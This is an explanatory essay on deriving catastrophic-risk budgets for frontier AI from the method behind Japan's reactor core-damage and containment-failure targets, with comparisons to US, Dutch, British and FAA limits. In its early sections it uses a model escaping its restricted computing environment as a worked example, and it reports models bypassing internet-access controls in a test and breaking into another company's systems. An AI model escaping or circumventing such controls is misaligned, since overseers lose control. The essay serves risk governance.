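# Setting catastrophic-risk budgets for frontier AI deployments by the method behind Japan's reactor core-damage targets

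## Safety goals, risk budgets and the terms they use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, and a model might act outside its developer's control. If society will accept only a limited total risk of catastrophe from these models, how much of that risk may a single deployment account for?

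Nuclear regulators set a limit on how much risk a power reactor may add for people nearby. From that limit they derive target frequencies for failures inside the plant, which engineers can estimate. The equivalent for AI is a risk budget, which is the share of a total permitted risk that goes to one developer, training run, deployment or kind of harm.

### Frequency, probability and risk

Risk analysts break the question "what is the risk?" into three questions, which the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) lists as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A description of risk is therefore a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences.

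Likelihood can be expressed as a frequency or a probability. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A probability is a number between 0 and 1. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of f per year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). The two measures differ for common events. At two events a year, the frequency is 2 and the probability is about 0.86. At one event in 10,000 years, they agree to within 0.005 per cent, and reactor specialists often use the words interchangeably. For example, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) describes core damage frequency as a probability per reactor-year.

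Probability can also express uncertainty about the frequency itself. For example, an analyst might be 90 per cent confident that the true frequency of an accident lies between once in 100,000 years and once in 1,000 years. The National Research Council calls this the "probability of frequency" format.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying a frequency by a conditional probability gives the frequency of the worse event. Take some invented figures for AI, with the model-year (one model in service for one year) as the counterpart of the reactor-year. Suppose a model breaks out of its restricted computing environment once in 100 model-years, and one such breakout in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe:

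0.01 breakouts per model-year × 0.001 catastrophes per breakout = 0.00001 catastrophes per model-year

That is one catastrophe in 100,000 model-years. Twenty such models in service for a year would together carry a risk of about one in 5,000, so a fixed total risk budget allows less risk per model as the number of models grows. The second factor has to reflect conditions after a breakout, when the monitoring may also have failed, so the monitoring's everyday failure rate would be the wrong number to use.

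Risk to people has two measures. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one average person in a defined group dies from the activity. Societal risk is the yearly probability of an event that harms at least a given number of people. In a town of a million people, an activity that kills one person every year has the same individual risk, one in a million per year, as an activity that kills 1,000 people at once every 1,000 years on average. Their societal risks differ, because the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is zero for the first activity and about one in 1,000 for the second.

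Dutch reactor rules use both measures. According to the survey by Gordon and colleagues, the Netherlands limits the individual risk of death outside the plant to one in a million per year. It limits the frequency of accidents that kill n people, where n is more than ten, to 0.001/n² per year, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. An accident with 100 deaths may happen no more than once in ten million years, and one with 1,000 deaths no more than once in a billion years. The imagined thousand-death accident would just meet the Dutch limit on individual risk but exceed the limit on group risk by a factor of a million.

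A safety goal is a stated level of risk to people or society that an activity should not exceed. 更田 (Toyoshi Fuketa, 2025), a former chairman of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, describes two uses of the term in *安全目標を巡る議論について*, a talk on Japan's debate over safety goals. It can mean the level of risk people must accept if the technology is to go ahead, or the level operators and regulators should aim for as they improve protection. Fuketa distinguishes both from a performance goal, which sets how well each layer of protection must work for the safety goal to be met. For a reactor, a performance goal is a target frequency for an event inside the plant.

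A risk budget specifies who may use how much of the permitted risk, which neither kind of goal does. A safety goal for all of frontier AI, for example, would leave open whether one large developer could take up half of the permitted risk, or whether a model for internal use should count against the same total as a public chatbot.

### What a reactor risk assessment calculates

A reactor's core holds the nuclear fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts the core as the first physical barrier between radioactivity and the public. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still has to be cooled. In the boiling-water reactors that the NRC describes, the main pumps run on grid power, and if the grid fails, diesel generators or steam from the core can drive other pumps. If all of these pumps stop, the fuel overheats and may melt, which is called core damage.

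The reactor sits inside the containment, which NRC's *Containment structure* defines as a gas-tight shell or other enclosure that confines radioactive products in an accident. It is usually a dome of steel-reinforced concrete, and in a typical boiling-water plant the walls are 1 to 1.5 metres thick. A reactor can therefore suffer core damage without seriously harming anyone outside if the containment holds.

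Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the possible accident sequences and combines their frequencies and consequences into an estimate of risk. Older Japanese texts call it PSA, for probabilistic safety assessment. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the work into three levels.

Level 1 estimates how often the core suffers damage. The analyst first estimates how often an initiating event occurs, such as a break in a cooling pipe. An event tree then branches on whether each response the plant needs succeeds or fails, such as the emergency pumps starting or the operators acting correctly. For each branching point, a fault tree traces how smaller failures, such as those of a valve or motor, could combine to disable the whole system. As NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability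 of each sequence of failures that leads to the outcome. The sum over all sequences that end in core damage is the core damage frequency (CDF).

Level 2 covers what happens to the containment in those damaged-core accidents, including whether water can still cool the debris and whether steam generator tubes rupture. This analysis gives the amount and timing of any release. It also gives the containment failure frequency (CFF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the containment stops holding back radioactive material.

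Level 3 estimates the harm the released material does to people and land. This harm includes early injuries, later cancers and contaminated ground, and it depends on wind, rain, the number of people nearby and how fast they leave.

The output of each level is a conditional input to the next, as NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* puts it. In simplified form, with only deaths that follow a containment failure counted, the chain is:

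CFF = CDF × probability of containment failure, given core damage

individual risk = CFF × probability of death, given containment failure

A full assessment treats different accidents separately, because some leave the containment in a much worse state than others. Uncertainty also grows from Level 1 to Level 3. According to the NRC, engineers know the protective systems in Level 1 well, while Level 3 has the widest uncertainties because it includes factors as variable as wind direction. Regulators can avoid part of that difficulty by setting targets near the start of the chain. In the United States, according to Gordon and colleagues, the health objectives typically serve as the technical basis for substitute measures such as CDF, which staff use in decisions. Japan's targets for core damage and containment failure likewise come from a limit on individual risk.

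### From a training run to a released model

A frontier model is a network of numerical connections. A computer adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, as it processes examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that is spent on compute, meaning specialised chips and the infrastructure to run them. Developers first train the model on very large datasets. They then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, so a model's abilities can still change after the first and largest training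 run ends.

A risk budget matters most when a developer decides whether to go on. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) name two such decisions, starting a final large training run and deploying the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

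During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment. It relies mainly on that isolation and on monitoring to prevent harm, since it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour to do so. This stage still carries risk. In July 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported, OpenAI models bypassed the controls on their internet access during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, so a budget that counted risk only from release would not have covered the incident.

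The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike in development, the system is now doing real work. At OpenAI, it can have access to the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. Staff may also use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Few people use the model at this stage, but it can access much more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced future systems internally first.

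External deployment opens the model to customers or the public. The number of users and uses jumps, and some of those users will try to cause harm. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so they can watch how people use a model and withdraw it if necessary. Others publish the weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and its safeguards are easier to remove. That complicates any budget per model-year, because a published model may stay in use indefinitely and its developer cannot end the count of model-years by switching it off, as it could with a hosted model.

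The stages are harder to separate in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard sequence of development, deployment and operation but warns that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, blur the boundaries. Kwon and Casper add that a company may continuously retrain and reconnect an internal system, with no release date to prompt a fresh assessment. Checks can also take place within a stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A budget could therefore apply to the training run, staff use, release or each further year in service.

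### Capability thresholds and limits on risk

Developers already make some of these decisions by rules that mostly concern what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

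That describes an ability, but not how likely a serious attack is or how many people one would hurt. A limit on risk, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, has to include both likelihood and severity. One of their examples is a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A safety goal is a limit of this type for a whole activity, and a risk budget is one for a part of it.

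A capability threshold and a risk threshold can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It crosses the same capability threshold whether its developer offers it to 200 vetted biologists or to anyone with an internet connection, but the expected harm could differ enormously. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold by itself also does not set how much risk is allowed to remain once safeguards are in place.

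Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because they can test for it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common approach in company safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* quantifies the severity of harm it covers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but describes its risk tiers in terms of capability. Some laws use the amount of computation that went into training, which is an even less direct measure of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Koessler and colleagues regard such compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

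They also describe how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A developer or regulator sets the limit, maps the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the threshold. The procedure resembles the step from a safety goal to a performance goal, except that core damage is an event, with a frequency that an analyst can multiply by a conditional probability. An ability is a property of the model and has no frequency, so to calculate a risk from it the analyst still needs an event, such as a breakout or a successful misuse, and an estimate of how often models with that ability would produce one.

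## How Japan derived its reactor targets from a limit on individual risk

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government on reactor regulation until 2012, worked out how rare core damage should be in two stages. In December 2003, its expert panel published a draft safety goal that limited an individual's yearly risk of death. In March 2006, the panel's report *発電用軽水型原子炉施設の性能目標について* converted that limit into performance goals for core damage frequency (CDF) and containment failure frequency (CFF).

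### The 2003 draft goals

The panel began with a goal in words. Radiation from the use of nuclear energy should not significantly add to the health risks that the public already faces in daily life. The panel then gave two numerical limits, which the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (2010) summarised in *核燃料施設性能目標策定に係る技術的基盤の検討*, a review of performance goals for nuclear fuel plants:

- For people near the site boundary, the average individual's risk of acute death from radiation in an accident should not exceed about one in a million per year.
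- For people within a certain distance of the facility, the average individual's risk of death from a cancer due to such radiation should not exceed about one in a million per year.

Acute death follows soon after a very high dose, so the people closest to the plant run nearly all of that risk. A much lower dose can cause cancer years later, so that risk extends over a wider area. Ken Muramatsu, a risk analyst, told an expert committee that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency set up to study safety goals (安全目標に関する検討委員会, 2024) that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose at low doses, whereas the risk of death climbs steeply at high doses. The 2003 draft left open how far from the plant the cancer limit should apply.

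Both limits apply to the average risk across a group, so a household that is usually downwind of the plant could face a risk above one in a million while the plant still met both limits.

Fuketa recounts that the panel chose the probability of death because people who manage risk in very different nuclear activities could use it as a common measure of how far their precautions should go. The panel did not mean that one death per million people per year was acceptable.

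The limits cover accidents caused by events inside the plant, such as random equipment failures and mistakes by operators or maintenance staff, and by events outside it, such as earthquakes, tsunamis, floods and aircraft crashes. They exclude the normal operation of power reactors, for which regulators already had dose targets. The panel wanted a trial period before anyone applied the goals to high-level waste disposal, where the risk lasts far longer than a reactor's working life.

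*安全目標検討合同WGの活動について* (成宮 [Narumiya], 2026) gives the panel's reasons for its other exclusions. The panel left out workers because radiation and workplace safety laws already protected them. It left out sabotage, which had no such substitute protection, because nobody had quantified the risk and experts had not properly discussed how much protection to demand. It left out land contamination and social disruption because both were hard to quantify and nobody had settled on a tolerable level. A plant could therefore meet both limits even if its worst accidents would force a whole region to evacuate, provided that few people died of radiation.

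Designers and operators had to plan and carry out all reasonably practicable measures to keep the risk below one in a million. If they did, an estimate above that figure would not by itself mean that the plant had missed the goal, because the goal was "about" one in a million. The panel also wanted regulators to apply the goals to the rules as a whole first, and to individual plants only after some experience. If a plant's estimate came out too high, regulators would look for the weakness in their own rules, then decide whether the plant was safe under the revised rules.

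### From the risk of death to a containment target

Only a Level 3 assessment gives a figure that can be compared directly with the one-in-a-million limits, but its uncertainties are wide. To avoid them, the panel chose targets for the reactor itself, core damage frequency (CDF) and containment failure frequency (CFF).

It started from the far end of the chain. Suppose the containment has failed. How likely is a person nearby to die?

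The answer depends first on the source term, meaning the amount, type and timing of the release. The panel assumed a very unlikely but large accident in which the containment fails and the release is big enough to kill people nearby, either quickly or through cancer. It drew on Japanese research and on risk assessments from the United States and elsewhere.

The panel then worked out who would receive the radiation, using weather and population data for a hypothetical site so that one target could apply to every plant in the country.

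Evacuation and sheltering reduce the dose, and a generous assumption about them would have allowed more frequent containment failures. The panel gave them only cautious credit. The result was a deliberately high estimate of the conditional probability of death, which the panel treated as an upper bound. A target for containment failure follows by division:

CFF target = limit on individual risk ÷ probability of death, given containment failure

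The panel arrived at a CFF of about one in 100,000 per reactor-year. That implies a conditional probability of about 0.1:

0.000001 deaths per person per year ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001 containment failures per reactor-year

The 0.1 is inferred from the two published figures. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency describes how the panel estimated the probability but gives no value for it. Since the target is a round power of ten, the panel's result could have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.3, or lower if the panel added a margin when it rounded. The target also had to satisfy two limits, so the higher of the two conditional probabilities, for acute death or cancer death, would have determined it.

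A British calculation in the same review suggests how much the weather matters. British regulators took a plant that only just met their limits on accident frequency, and assumed that any dose above one sievert would kill. Before they allowed for wind and weather, the risk to someone off the site was about three in 10,000 per year. Allowing for changing winds and weather cut it by a factor of nearly 30, to slightly more than one in 100,000. By that comparison 0.1 looks cautious, although the British figures combine many sizes of accident and the Japanese panel considered only a large one.

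An overestimate at this step makes the target stricter than it needs to be. If the true probability of death after a containment failure were 0.01, a reactor exactly at the CFF target would expose its neighbours to a risk of one in ten million per year, a tenth of the limit.

### Why the core damage target rests on a judgement

The limit on deaths restricts only CFF, so it cannot determine how much of the protection should come from a low CDF and how much from a strong containment. Each of these imaginary reactors would meet the CFF target and pose the same risk to its neighbours:

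| CDF per reactor-year | Probability of containment failure, given core damage | CFF per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The panel reasoned that if two reactors pose the same risk to the public, the one with fewer core-damage accidents is preferable. It did not want to expect too much of the containment, and it set the CDF target at about one in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that frequency the containment has to hold in nine core-damage accidents out of ten. This 0.1 is also an inference, from the ratio of the two targets. The whole chain is then:

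0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The same reasoning could have supported an even lower CDF, which would have relied even less on the containment. An American precedent suggests why regulators might stop at one in 10,000. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed that figure as a trial goal for large-scale melting of the fuel, along with a separate limit on large releases after a melt. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee thought sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures would make it difficult to show with great confidence that melting was much rarer than that. The committee set separate targets because it was wary of relying too much on prevention, while the Japanese panel did so because it was wary of relying too much on containment.

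A Japanese reactor has to meet both targets. Suppose a reactor has a CDF of one in 20,000 and a containment that fails in half of its core-damage accidents. Its CFF is one in 40,000, so it meets the core damage target but misses the containment target. A second reactor has a CDF of one in 2,000 and a containment that fails in only one in 100 such accidents, so its CFF is one in 200,000. It meets the containment target and its neighbours are safer than the first reactor's, but it misses the core damage target by a factor of five.

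Muramatsu told the expert committee that the gap between a plant's CDF and its CFF shows how well its measures against severe accidents work, and that the gap between CFF and the risk of death reflects emergency planning and how the weather disperses a release.

### What an estimate has to include

The panel said that analysts should work out how uncertain a plant's estimate is before comparing the mean with the target. For quantities like these, the mean usually lies above the median, because a few very high possible values pull it up. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, the mean is about 1.6 times the median with an error factor of 5 and about 2.7 times the median with an error factor of 10. So if two plants have the same median, the one that analysts understand less well is less likely to meet the target.

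An estimate also has to cover the same causes of core damage as the target. A reactor safety review on Shimane prefecture's website gives a mean CDF of 1.8 in 100 million per reactor-year, with an error factor of about 5. That is more than 5,000 times lower than the target, but it covers only accidents that start inside the plant while it is running. The target also covers earthquakes and tsunamis, which can matter more. Muramatsu told the committee that in NUREG-1150, an American study of five plants, earthquakes and fires tended to contribute more to CDF than internal failures did.

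The panel warned in 2006 that estimates for natural hazards were more uncertain and that analysts had little experience with them. The Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011 bore out this warning. The panel expected to revise the targets as the methods improved.

At the committee's first meeting, Fuketa recalled a debate about catastrophic eruptions in Kyushu, in southern Japan, which no reactor in the affected area could be expected to survive. Some volcanologists thought such eruptions might happen about once in 7,000 years, though this was not an established view. On that estimate, eruptions alone would give a reactor there a CDF of about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, already above the target. In 2018 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced the earlier regulators, concluded that society tolerates this risk, since no other safety rules or disaster plans provide for such an eruption. Social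 tolerance therefore took precedence over the numerical target for the largest eruptions. Fuketa lists the question among those on which Japan still needs social agreement.

### Six reactors on one site

The safety goal limits the risk to an individual, but the performance goals apply to a single reactor. Someone who lives beside six reactors faces the risk from all six. The panel noted this in 2006 and asked users of the targets to account for the number of reactors on a site.

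Suppose that each of six reactors has a CFF of exactly one in 100,000 per year, and that their accidents are independent. With the inferred probability of death of 0.1:

6 × 0.00001 = 0.00006 containment failures per year at the site

0.00006 × 0.1 = 0.000006 individual risk per year

Every reactor meets its CFF target, but the neighbours still face six times the permitted risk. To return that risk to one in a million, the operator would have to cut each reactor's CFF to one in 600,000. If the containments still held in nine out of ten core-damage accidents, each reactor's CDF would have to fall to one in 60,000.

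Accidents at reactors on the same site are often not independent. One earthquake or tsunami can disable the power supply of several reactors at once, as happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where three cores melted. In the extreme case, the six containments fail together or not at all. The site then has one such disaster in 100,000 years on average, but the release may be six times as large. If that raised a nearby resident's probability of death from 0.1 to 0.6, the individual risk would again be six in a million a year. It could be higher, since the probability of acute death rises steeply with dose, but it could not exceed one in 100,000 a year, because the probability of death after the accident cannot exceed 1.

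Societal risk still differs between the two cases, because six linked reactors produce fewer but larger accidents than six independent ones.

Simple multiplication is therefore only a starting point, and analysts need a model of how accidents at neighbouring reactors interact. In her doctoral thesis, *原子炉施設の重大事故時のソースターム及び敷地境界近傍の影響解析に関する研究*, 舟山京子 (Kyoko Funayama, 2017) developed a method for estimating the off-site effects of accidents at sites with several reactors. British regulators deal with part of the problem by setting separate targets for each facility and for the whole site.

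### The American goals and their substitutes

The NRC had adopted its own safety goals in 1986, expressed as a share of the risks people already face. Within a mile of the site boundary, an average person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. Within ten miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from cancer with any other cause.

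Muramatsu told the committee that, given the mortality statistics of the time, the American limits came to about five in ten million per year for prompt death and two in a million for cancer death. Japan's limit of one in a million is twice the American limit for prompt death and half the one for cancer death.

The American method has the advantage of a built-in justification, because a thousandth of an existing risk is plainly a small addition to it. The Japanese panel expressed the same idea in its qualitative goal, but then chose a fixed figure, which stays the same if ordinary accidents or cancers become less common. The NRC also set a goal for society as a whole, that the risk from nuclear power should be no greater than the risk from realistic alternative ways to generate electricity. Fuketa notes that the NRC had air pollution from coal plants in mind.

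American regulators also use substitute targets nearer the reactor. The first is familiar, a CDF below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Narumiya lists two others:

- The frequency of a large early release should be below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.
- For new light-water designs, the frequency of any large release should be below one in a million per reactor-year.

The American target for large early releases has the same value as Japan's CFF target but counts fewer accidents. "Early" generally means before people nearby have had time to leave. If a containment holds for two days and then leaks, the accident counts towards Japan's CFF, but it might not count as an early release in the United States. The Japanese target is therefore stricter on paper for slow accidents, but the American one follows the risk of prompt death more closely, because a release after an evacuation causes few prompt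 deaths even if it contaminates a lot of land.

Other countries have chosen similar values. Muramatsu cited an international survey in which most targets for core damage were between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year, and most targets for containment failure or large releases were about ten times lower. Some targets were legal requirements, others were only aims, and some applied only to new plants, so similar numbers can have very different practical effects.

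### Reactors for which core damage is the wrong event

The 2006 targets apply only to light-water power reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In these reactors, a large release generally requires the fuel to overheat and the containment to fail, so these two events account for most of the danger.

Other designs can fail differently. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor holds its fuel in tiny particles with ceramic coatings that withstand great heat. Radioactive material might leak slowly through many damaged coatings without anything like a core melt. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is already liquid in normal operation, so melting cannot mark the start of an accident. A fast reactor with solid fuel can suffer core damage, but its coolant and containment behave differently, so the two factors of 0.1 might not apply to it even if the safety goal did.

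The panel proposed no figures for such reactors. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the panel wanted to gain experience with the light-water targets first, then find out whether other reactors needed separate ones. The panel also left fuel facilities for later, and the agency found in its review that no single event could represent the varied accidents at a fuel-reprocessing plant.

Japanese regulators did use risk assessment for one fast reactor, the prototype Monju, which had no operating record. Muramatsu said that the safety review approved it on condition that the operator complete a probabilistic risk assessment before start-up and search systematically for possible accidents. These conditions gave regulators a way to look for unfamiliar failures but did not establish how frequent a failure could be.

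Another solution is to set a permitted frequency for each level of harm, whatever the cause. The NRC history includes a "frequency-consequence target" of this type for advanced reactors that do not use light water. The British regulators' targets for a single facility follow the same principle. In the version that the Japanese agency reviewed, accidents that could give someone off-site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts should together happen no more than once in ten years, and those that could give more than 1,000 millisieverts no more than once in 10,000 years. For both ranges, the regulators also set an objective for the frequency that is 100 times lower.

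Such a scale can apply to a water-cooled reactor, a gas-cooled reactor or a fuel plant, but the analyst has to estimate off-site doses, with all the uncertainties of Level 3.

The United States has moved towards letting reactor designers choose how to measure risk. While drafting Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors, the NRC considered making its two health objectives legally binding. Industry groups objected that this would limit new designs and other methods of analysis. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NRC decided against it and instead proposed that each applicant define a measure of total plant risk, or a set of substitutes, that suits the design and shows an acceptable risk to the public. This avoids requiring core damage as a measure for reactors where it means little, but regulators then have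 to judge whether the applicant's chosen events cover the ways the design could hurt people.

### The caesium limit and the goals' status in 2026

The Nuclear Safety Commission never formally adopted the draft goals. The Nuclear Regulation Authority took them up after the Fukushima accident and in April 2013 agreed that the 2003 draft was a sufficient basis for discussion. In a later explanation of its rules, it listed the 2006 CDF and CFF targets as part of the agreement. The authority also decided to apply the goals to all power reactors, because Japanese law now allowed regulators to impose new standards on existing plants.

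The Authority added its own goal that accidents releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 should happen no more than about once in a million reactor-years. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so it can keep land uninhabitable long after an accident. The goal covers some of the damage that the 2003 panel left out, although terrorism remains excluded.

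The new goal limits the amount released, which makes it easier to check because the analyst can stop at Level 2. But it sets no limit on harm to society, such as how much land an accident may contaminate or how many people it may displace. The same release could do very different damage in different weather.

The caesium limit can also be stricter than the older targets. If a reactor is exactly at the CFF target, no more than one in ten of its containment failures may release over 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. If all of them released that much, its CFF would have to fall to one in a million per year, a tenth of the 2006 target. With the inferred probability of death of 0.1, the individual risk would then be one in ten million per year. The caesium limit is therefore stricter than the limit on deaths for reactors whose containment failures usually cause large releases.

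The Authority said in 2013 that it aims to achieve the goals through regulation, and in 2016 that they are not standards. In 2018 its advisory committees argued that nobody could yet use probabilities alone to compare the goals with the safety its rules achieve, and that nobody should. A study team concluded in 2021 that it was worthwhile to keep discussing safety goals, but not necessarily to set them.

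Operators do have to assess their plants' safety after they restart and report the results, including an evaluation of caesium releases. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Authority comments on these reports but does not review and approve them. They also report that Japanese operators' estimates of CDF generally lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. Those estimates are already 10 to 100 times below the target, and they argue that adopting it now would give operators little reason to improve.

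In 2026 the goals still have no legal force, and Zheng and colleagues call them "interim". The meaning of "safety goal" is also still disputed. 成川隆文 (Takafumi Narukawa, 2025) collected the expert committee's views in *質問票回答のまとめ*, and one unresolved question was whether a safety goal should define what regulation has to achieve or describe a socially desirable state. In June 2026 Narumiya, speaking for a working group of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, urged the Authority to reopen the discussion and adopt formal goals, even imperfect ones that it could improve with use. Participants at the group's workshop suggested a policy statement like the American one and wanted the goals to cover long evacuations, widespread land contamination and social disruption, for which Japan's only numerical limit is the caesium figure.

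## Choosing the top-level goal for frontier AI

Japan's limit on individual risk is one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other industries, and found that many regulators use the same figure. A government could also adopt it as a safety goal for frontier AI, but a limit on individual risk allows more deaths as the number of people at risk grows, and AI could harm people anywhere in the world.

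### What one in a million allows worldwide

Suppose that frontier AI puts all 8 billion people at equal risk, and that each person's risk of death is exactly one in a million per year. On average, AI then kills 8,000 people a year:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Those deaths could come singly or all at once. If each event kills N people at random, the limit allows 8,000 ÷ N events a year. The Dutch rule for a nuclear plant, extended far beyond any reactor accident, gives very different answers:

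| Deaths in one event | Individual limit, whole world at risk | Dutch rule for one nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 times a year | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 8 times a year | once in a billion years |
| 1 million | once in 125 years | once in 10¹⁵ years |
| 8 billion | once in a million years | once in 6 × 10²² years |

An AI industry could therefore kill 1,000 people eight times a year, or a million people about once in 125 years, and still meet the Japanese limit.

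Japan's limit produces a strict reactor target because a containment failure gives the neighbours an inferred probability of death of about 0.1. If an AI disaster kills 1,000 random people, the average person's probability of dying in it is only 1,000 in 8 billion, or 0.000000125:

0.000001 ÷ 0.000000125 = 8 disasters per year

A reactor's accidents all threaten the same small population nearby. If 10,000 people live close to a plant, the limit on individual risk allows an average of one death among them per century, so serious accidents must be rare. When the victims could be anyone, each disaster adds very little to the average person's risk, and the limit no longer keeps disasters rare.

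An individual limit would still protect a group that AI put in particular danger. If attacks that killed 1,000 people always struck the same city of a million, each resident would have a 0.001 probability of dying in each attack, and the limit would allow only one attack in 1,000 years. A goal for AI could keep an individual limit for such cases, but it needs another way to control large events.

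### Limits on how often many people die

One option is to limit the frequency of any event above a given death toll. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this for accidents in which radiation kills 100 or more people. The figure comes from an earlier British study of tolerable risk. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's 2010 review, that study concluded that an accident that kills between 100 and several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

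The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps one in 100,000 per year as the upper of two levels for the total risk from a site. ONR regards any risk above that level as unacceptable. An existing site may then continue only if its operator can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should also seek a longer-term plan. The lower level is one in 10 million per year. Below it, operators still have a legal duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but inspectors stop pressing for improvements if the estimate is credible. In the draft, ONR calls this lower level a "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target.

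A two-level limit would suit AI because it separates risks that should stop a deployment from risks too low to deserve much attention. The British figures are harder to transfer because they apply to a single site. If 200 sites were each at the upper level, the yearly probability of an accident killing a hundred people at one of them would be about one in 500. A ceiling for all frontier AI covers a whole industry, so it could reasonably be looser than a limit for one plant.

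Risk limits in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths, in which British authorities considered one in a million per year acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set the acceptable level for fixed installations and tunnels at one in 100 billion. Copying an existing limit would therefore mean choosing among figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

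### Limits on expected casualties

The US regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR) limits the risk a space launch may pose to the public. The expected number of public casualties, counting both deaths and serious injuries, may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, which is an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty per launch.

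The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to allow 0.00003 expected casualties from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with a single total of 0.0001. By then the US Air Force had made more than 5,000 launches under the old limits and had decided it could adopt the new one without harming public safety. The FAA also chose to round estimates to one significant figure because they are so uncertain, so a launch estimated at 0.000149 passes. Even at the new limit, 5,000 launches would cause half a casualty on average, so a record with no casualties is weak evidence that launches are safer than the limit requires.

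The FAA gave launch and re-entry separate risk budgets because they are separate events, and a vehicle whose launch fails never reaches re-entry. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that neither budget covers a vehicle that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth. The FAA agreed that it does not regulate this risk, since the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. An AI budget that started only at release would similarly miss the risks that arise before release.

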